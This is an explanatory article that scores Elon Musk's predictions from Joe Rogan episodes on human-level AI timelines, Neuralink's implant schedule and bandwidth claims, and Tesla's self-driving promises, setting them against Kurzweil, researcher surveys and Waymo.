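Kurzweil told Rogan that he has forecast human-level AI by 2029 since 1999, and that several hundred people at a Stanford conference on his prediction thought it would take a hundred years. His forecast is scored Open, and it looks far better now than it did then.

Musk's 2020 forecast was closer to Kurzweil's than it seemed at the time. Kurzweil's date for AI matching people was about four years later than Musk's. The Independent's *Elon Musk claims AI will overtake humans 'in less than five years'* reported a gap of twenty years because it compared Musk's forecast with Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the singularity, when he expects AI to have multiplied human intelligence enormously.

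Most AI researchers expected a much longer wait. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The respondents' combined answers put the chance of machines outperforming people at every task at 10 percent by 2027 and 50 percent by 2047. A survey the year before had put the 50 percent date at 2060. Respondents also thought it would be more than two decades before AI had a 50 percent chance of solving a problem like the Riemann hypothesis, but AI took three years to do so.

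The comparison with Musk isn't entirely fair to the researchers. Grace and colleagues asked them when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, including physical work, which is harder than being smarter than any human. The answers also depended heavily on the wording. When asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, the researchers gave even odds of it happening by 2116. Neither date deserves much weight, because researchers who had thought carefully about this would presumably have given dates much closer together.

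*Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) challenged Musk's 2029 date. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, had proposed five tasks, and Musk would win the bet if AI could do at least three of them in 2029. They included understanding a film, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and turning ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Musk didn't take the bet. The cooking still looks hard, but AI now looks much more likely to manage the proofs. About 45 percent of the papers that OpenAI posted in October 2026 came with computer-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean*.

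Musk's deadline of the end of 2025 will turn out closer than Kurzweil's 2029 if AI matches people at every kind of thinking before 2028, the halfway point. By Legg's estimate this is more likely than not, at least for a typical person's abilities, but by Hassabis's estimate Kurzweil's date is more likely to be closer. Musk's date will be closer than the researchers' 2047 if AI reaches that level before about 2037, which now seems likely.

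So Musk could miss his date and still be closer than almost everyone else. The scoring rules count this as Late. For someone deciding how soon to prepare for powerful AI, believing Musk in 2024 would also have been a less harmful mistake than believing the survey.

But being early is only a small error if the forecaster sticks to the date. Someone who says every year that AI will surpass people within two years will be right eventually, but nobody will have learned much from the forecast. Kurzweil has kept the same date since 1999, whereas anyone relying on Musk's would have had to change their plans repeatedly. The timing also mattered to investors. Morris noted that Musk was trying to persuade them to put billions into xAI when he forecast superhuman AI by the end of 2025.

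## Did Neuralink and Tesla's self-driving cars arrive when he said?

Neuralink and Tesla's self-driving cars mostly did not arrive when Musk said they would. Neuralink first put its device in a person nearly four years after Musk told Rogan it might do so within a year. His record on self-driving cars was even worse, but he made the promises with specific dates outside the show. The one driving feature he told Rogan was about to arrive came out seven weeks later.

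| Claim on the show | Episode | Deadline | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink will announce something at least ten times better than anything else "in a few months" | #1169 | March 2019, if "a few" can mean six | Late, going by the number of electrodes |
| Tesla is "about to release" software that drives from highway on-ramp to exit | #1169 | End of 2018, on a fair reading | Hit, for supervised driving |
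| Neuralink "may be able to" implant a device in a person in less than a year | #1470 | 7 May 2021 | Late, delay factor 3.7 |
| The device could restore sight, walking, speech and memory | #1470 | None | Not scorable |
| People won't need to talk in five to ten years | #1470 | 7 May 2030 | Open |
| There could "probably" be a whole-brain interface in 25 years | #1470 | 7 May 2045 | Open |

### Would a faster link help people keep up with AI?

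Musk's argument for Neuralink, which grew out of his fear of AI, is that people are already cyborgs with a slow connection to their devices. In #1169, he said that a phone remembers and calculates for its owner, but only a "tiny straw" of information runs between the two. In #1470, he guessed that thumbs send at most 100 bits per second. Computers exchange billions, and he said that to a fast enough computer, dealing with a person would be like talking to a tree. He argued that a fast brain link would make AI a third layer of the mind, on top of the limbic system and the cortex, the part that plans and reasons.

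His estimate for thumb typing was generous, as he admitted. People type about 36 words a minute on a phone, or three letters a second. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that each letter of English carries only about one bit of information, because the language is so predictable. That makes the true rate about 3 bits per second.

People may be limited by how fast they think rather than how fast they move their thumbs, so this may not help Musk's case as much as it seems to. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at Caltech, compared people's speeds at many tasks in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024). Expert typists, video game players and memory champions all managed about 10 bits per second, even though the senses take in about a billion. If people can't think any faster than that, most of a faster connection's capacity would go unused. Zheng and Meister suggested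 that Musk use a telephone, since they predicted that his brain would communicate through an implant at only about 10 bits per second.

Neuralink's results fit their prediction so far. The company measures speed with a game in which the patient moves a cursor to a highlighted square on a grid and clicks it. The usual formula is:

bits per second = log₂(squares − 1) × (correct clicks − wrong clicks) ÷ seconds

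Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first patient, reached 8 bits per second in 2024. On a grid of 1,225 squares, where each correct click conveys about 10 bits, that would be 47 correct clicks a minute. Neuralink's engineers reached about 10 bits per second with an ordinary mouse. For Arbaugh, who is paralysed below the shoulders, 8 bits per second is a wonderful result, but an engineer with working hands would have gained no speed from the implant.

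There are two decent objections to Zheng and Meister. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times that they had left out the unconscious signals that keep a person upright, which would raise their figure enormously. He may be right, but sending those signals to a computer wouldn't help anyone keep up with AI. Musk's argument is more relevant. He told Rogan that the brain spends "a lot of effort compressing a complex concept into words", and that the listener recovers only part of it. A device that sent the concept itself could avoid this loss, but nobody knows how to read a complex concept from the firing of neurons, or whether one person's pattern would make sense to another person.

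Even a perfect link might not keep people in charge. Musk says the cortex is much smarter than the limbic system but spends most of its effort trying to make the limbic system happy, and he hopes AI would serve the cortex in the same way. But the cortex and the limbic system evolved together in one body and die together. An AI on a company's servers has no such tie to its user, and bandwidth alone wouldn't create one.

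### The announcement

In September 2018 Musk said Neuralink would have something to announce in a few months. It held its first public presentation on 16 July 2019, just over ten months later. Even if "a few" means six, the wait was 1.7 times as long as he predicted.

The accompanying paper described flexible threads, thinner than a hair, that a robot sewed into the brains of rats. One system had 3,072 electrodes, the contacts that pick up signals from neurons. That was roughly 30 times as many as the Utah array, then the standard implant for research with paralysed people, which had about 100. It was only eight times as many as the 384 sites that Neuropixels, a probe for animal research, could record from at once.

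"Better than anything else" is an exaggeration, though. Paralysed people had been moving cursors with Utah arrays for more than a decade, and Neuralink had no patients. It led in hardware but hadn't yet shown that its hardware would help patients more than existing implants did.

### The first patient

In episode #1470, Musk said that Neuralink might implant its device in a person in "less than a year". About nine minutes later he spoke of "a shot at probably putting in a person within a year", adding that he meant a healthy patient who had regained some lost function, according to Rev. He was hedging, and Futurism kept the hedges when it quoted him.

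Surgeons in Phoenix implanted the device in Arbaugh on 28 January 2024. That was 44.7 months after the episode:

44.7 months ÷ 12 months ≈ 3.7

The implant came almost 33 months after the deadline. But it met Musk's fuller description, since Arbaugh was soon playing chess on a computer with his thoughts.

This was one of at least five such forecasts. In December 2021, for example, Musk told a conference that "we hope to have this in our first humans" the next year if the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it, Fortune reported.

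| When he said it | First human implant by | Months forecast | Months taken | Delay factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | End of 2020 | 17.5 | 54.4 | 3.1 |
| May 2020, JRE #1470 | May 2021 | 12 | 44.7 | 3.7 |
| February 2021 | End of 2021 | 11 | 35.9 | 3.3 |
| December 2021 | End of 2022 | 12.8 | 25.7 | 2.0 |
| November 2022 | End of May 2023 | 6 | 14 | 2.3 |

Musk's forecast on Rogan's show was the least accurate of the five. His later forecasts were better, but even when he said six months remained, the wait was more than twice that long.

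Neuralink first asked the FDA in early 2022 for permission to test the device in people, according to current and former employees who spoke to Reuters. The deadline Musk had given Rogan had already passed, so slow FDA review can't have caused the miss. Musk had warned Rogan that FDA approval is "not overnight", though, and preparing the safety evidence the agency requires presumably took time.

The FDA rejected the application. Its concerns included the lithium battery, whether the threads might move within the brain, and whether surgeons could remove the device without damaging tissue. The agency approved a trial in May 2023, after Neuralink had done more work.

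The worry about the threads was justified. In the weeks after Arbaugh's surgery, many of them pulled out of his brain, and The Wall Street Journal reported that only about 15 percent were still working. Neuralink rewrote the software that interprets the signals, and Arbaugh then beat his earlier speeds. Musk had told Rogan that the threads usually go in two or three millimetres. For the second patient, Neuralink planned to put some of them eight millimetres deep.

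### More patients and more repairs

Musk's forecast for the second operation was much more accurate. In Metacast's *Elon Musk Neuralink Update* (2024), a recording of a 10 July presentation, he said he hoped to do it "in the next week or so", and it took place that month. By then Neuralink had permission, a surgical team and a device that had already worked in one person, so less could go wrong.

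In an August 2024 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, Musk said that about 400 of the 1,024 electrodes in Neuralink's second patient were providing signals. He hoped to have ten patients by the end of the year, depending on regulators, but in January 2025 he counted three. Neuralink reported 12 in September 2025 and 21 in January 2026.

Musk accurately said in #1470 that the Neuralink device would be about an inch across, sit flush with the skull, charge wirelessly and connect by Bluetooth. This was a change from the 2019 design, which had a pod behind the ear. He plainly knew what his engineers were building, but he gave no separate date for these features, so the description doesn't count as a Hit.

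His claims about what the device could repair were far more ambitious. He told Rogan that "in principle" it could fix almost anything wrong with the brain. He said it could return sight to people who had lost the optic nerve, let quadriplegics walk, stop epileptic seizures, and restore speech after a stroke and memory in Alzheimer's disease. Fortune reported that many neuroscientists and rehabilitation specialists thought he was exaggerating what the technology could do.

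By January 2026, Neuralink had mainly shown that patients could use its implant to control computers and other devices. One patient, Brad Smith, who can't speak because of the nerve disease ALS, used his implant to type and an AI copy of his old voice to read the words aloud. This partly restores speech, but without repairing the brain. Neuralink was also developing Blindsight, an implant meant to provide sight by stimulating the visual cortex directly. Musk had hoped to implant it in a person for the first time in 2025. In January 2026 he said it was ready, pending regulatory approval.

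### No more talking

Rogan asked how many years it would be "before you don't have to talk". Musk said "maybe five years. Five to 10 years", if development kept accelerating. He called five the best case and said "10 years is more like it". Nothing of the kind was close by May 2025, five years later, but because he favoured ten, the claim stays Open until May 2030.

The prediction could come true in a weak sense. In 2023 a team at Stanford University decoded the attempted speech of a woman with ALS at 62 words a minute, a little under half the speed of ordinary conversation. But Musk was describing healthy people exchanging ideas faster and more precisely than words allow. He also said merging with AI would probably need "version 10 or something" of the device, and the first few versions would only treat brain injuries. It would be very surprising if healthy people could stop talking by his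 deadline, which is about three and a half years away.

The whole-brain interface looks harder still. Musk defined it as connecting "almost all the neurons" to an AI extension of oneself. A brain has about 86 billion neurons, and Arbaugh's implant has 1,024 electrodes. If each neuron needs its own electrode, the number must double about 26 times between January 2024 and May 2045:

log₂(86 billion ÷ 1,024) ≈ 26.3 doublings

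256 months ÷ 26.3 ≈ 9.7 months per doubling

Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found in 2011 that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. At that pace it would take nearly two centuries. Neuralink planned to reach 25,000 channels per implant in 2028, which is much faster but still only one doubling about every 13 months. One electrode can pick up several neurons, which would save a few doublings, and patients could have several implants. Neither would help much, because surgeons would also need to fit all those electrodes into a living brain without seriously damaging it.

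The later episodes add no confirmed Neuralink date, despite the title of *Elon Musk Explains How Neuralink Will Save Humans From The AI Apocalypse!*

### From on-ramp to exit

In episode #1169, Musk said Tesla was "about to release" software that would let a driver "just turn it on" and have the car drive from a highway on-ramp to an exit, according to The Singju Post. The car would also overtake other cars and change from one highway to another.

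Tesla released this feature, Navigate on Autopilot, in North America on 26 October 2018. At first the driver had to confirm every lane change, so it didn't quite match Musk's "just turn it on", but Tesla made confirmation optional in April 2019. Consumer Reports then tested the automatic lane changes and found them much worse than a human driver's, with the car cutting in too close to others. The forecast still seems to be a Hit, because the software did broadly what he described and came when he said.

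But the driver still had to supervise the car, and the conversation made it sound more autonomous than it was. When Rogan said "you're just meditating" while the car travels, Musk replied that it was "kind of eerie". He did explain that a car would slow down and try to wake a driver who stopped touching the wheel. But he also said of a driver filmed asleep in a moving Tesla, "At least our car doesn't crash." Tesla drivers had already died in crashes with Autopilot on, including one in California less than six months earlier.

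Rogan makes the same leap about his own Tesla. "My car just drives itself," he says in a clip that Musk shared, describing how it stops at red lights and changes lanes (quoted in Sportskeeda's *I press these buttons and it just takes off*). This may accurately describe what the car does on a good day, but it doesn't show that he could safely sleep in it.

Musk gave Rogan no other confirmed date for self-driving. He made no forecast about it in #1470. *Joe Rogan's interview with Elon Musk on February 10, 2021* (Shell, 2021) reports that in #1609 he expected journeys to become mainly about entertainment as cars grew more autonomous, without saying when. In #2223 he listed "solving autonomy so the cars can drive themselves" among Tesla's aims. Less than four weeks earlier, at the launch of Tesla's Cybercab, he had said he expected unsupervised driving in Texas and California the next year.

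### The promises he made elsewhere

Wikipedia lists more than a decade of Musk's predictions about self-driving Teslas. A few are specific enough to compare with what happened.

| When he said it | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | A Tesla will drive itself across America by the end of 2017 | An owner made a supervised crossing in December 2025; delay factor 7.7 |
| February 2019 | Self-driving will be "feature complete" in 2019 | Test drivers got it in October 2020, all US buyers in November 2022; delay factor 1.9 or 4.3 |
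| April 2019 | Over a million robotaxis in 2020 | Miss; delay factor already above 4 by February 2026 |
| January 2022 | Full self-driving will be safer than a human in 2022 | Miss; drivers still had to supervise |
| January 2025 | An unsupervised taxi service in Austin in June 2025 | The first rides without a safety monitor came in January 2026; delay factor 2.3 |

Musk made the 2019 "feature complete" promise on a podcast by the investment firm ARK Invest, which CleanTechnica covered the next day. He said he was certain of it and that it was "not a question mark". He used "feature complete" to mean that the car could find its owner in a car park and drive them all the way to their destination without their intervention. He said people would still need to supervise the car at first, and guessed that they could safely sleep during the trip by about the end of 2020. The software that Tesla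 gave test drivers in October 2020 could attempt most of a journey, but they had to correct it often, so even a rating of "Late" is generous.

Two months later he told investors Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road "next year for sure." He imagined owners sending their cars out to earn money when they weren't using them. At the same event he conceded that he was sometimes late but said he got things done. In early 2022 he was still saying he would be "shocked" if Tesla didn't achieve full self-driving (Electrek, 2022).

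In January 2025, a month before #2281, Musk told investors that the year would be "pivotal" and that things would "go ballistic next year" (Steiner, 2025, *Elon Musk reveals massive plans for Tesla and Optimus*). "Go ballistic" is too vague to test, but his promise to start a taxi service in Austin that June could be checked. Tesla opened one on 22 June 2025, but with an employee in the passenger seat to watch the road. Later that week, a new Tesla drove itself from the factory to its buyer with nobody inside. The delivery showed that the car could complete one trip alone, which is much easier than completing thousands safely.

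### Tesla beside Waymo

Tesla began giving rides in Austin without a monitor in the car on 22 January 2026. It started with "a few" such cars mixed into a larger fleet that still had monitors. That month Musk said the whole fleet, across Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, had more than 500 cars. But the Bay Area cars had human drivers, so far fewer were driverless.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. By February 2026 it had well over 2,000 cars and was giving more than 400,000 rides a week across six American metropolitan areas. It was years ahead of Tesla in driverless service, but its fleet was still far smaller than the million robotaxis Musk had promised for 2020.

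*Tesla's Not-A-Robotaxi Service* (2026), a post on DSHR's Blog, is scathing about the gap between Musk's claims and the service. The blogger had seen the Cybercab three times, always with a person driving. The post also cites a count by Electrek journalist Fred Lambert that put the Austin robotaxis' crash rate at four times that of human drivers. The comparison is shaky because the fleet was small and people don't report many of their minor crashes. But most of the robotaxis had monitors who could step in, so the count may understate how often the software would crash on its own.

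The best argument for Tesla is that it could catch up suddenly. Waymo's cars use laser sensors and detailed maps that the company prepares city by city. Tesla relies on cameras and trains its software on video from customers' cars, of which there are millions. If the software became safe enough to drive alone, Tesla could send it to a huge number of cars at once.

Musk has mostly blamed the delays on the difficulty of the problem. In 2021 he wrote that self-driving required solving a large part of real-world AI and that he hadn't expected it to be so hard, though "the difficulty is obvious in retrospect". The next year he described a series of "false dawns", in which progress looked fast and then levelled off. This is believable, because a car that handles 99 percent of situations can seem nearly finished even though the remaining 1 percent takes most of the work. In 2023 he called himself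 "the boy who cried FSD" (Full Self-Driving, Tesla's name for the software), and then said he thought it would be better than a human by the end of that year.

His explanation doesn't cover what Tesla told customers about hardware. From October 2016, Tesla said every new car had the equipment needed for full self-driving. It later had to replace the computers in many of those cars, and in January 2025 Musk admitted that it would have to replace the new computers too for owners who had bought the software. He called this "painful and difficult" and said he was "kind of glad that not that many people bought" the software.
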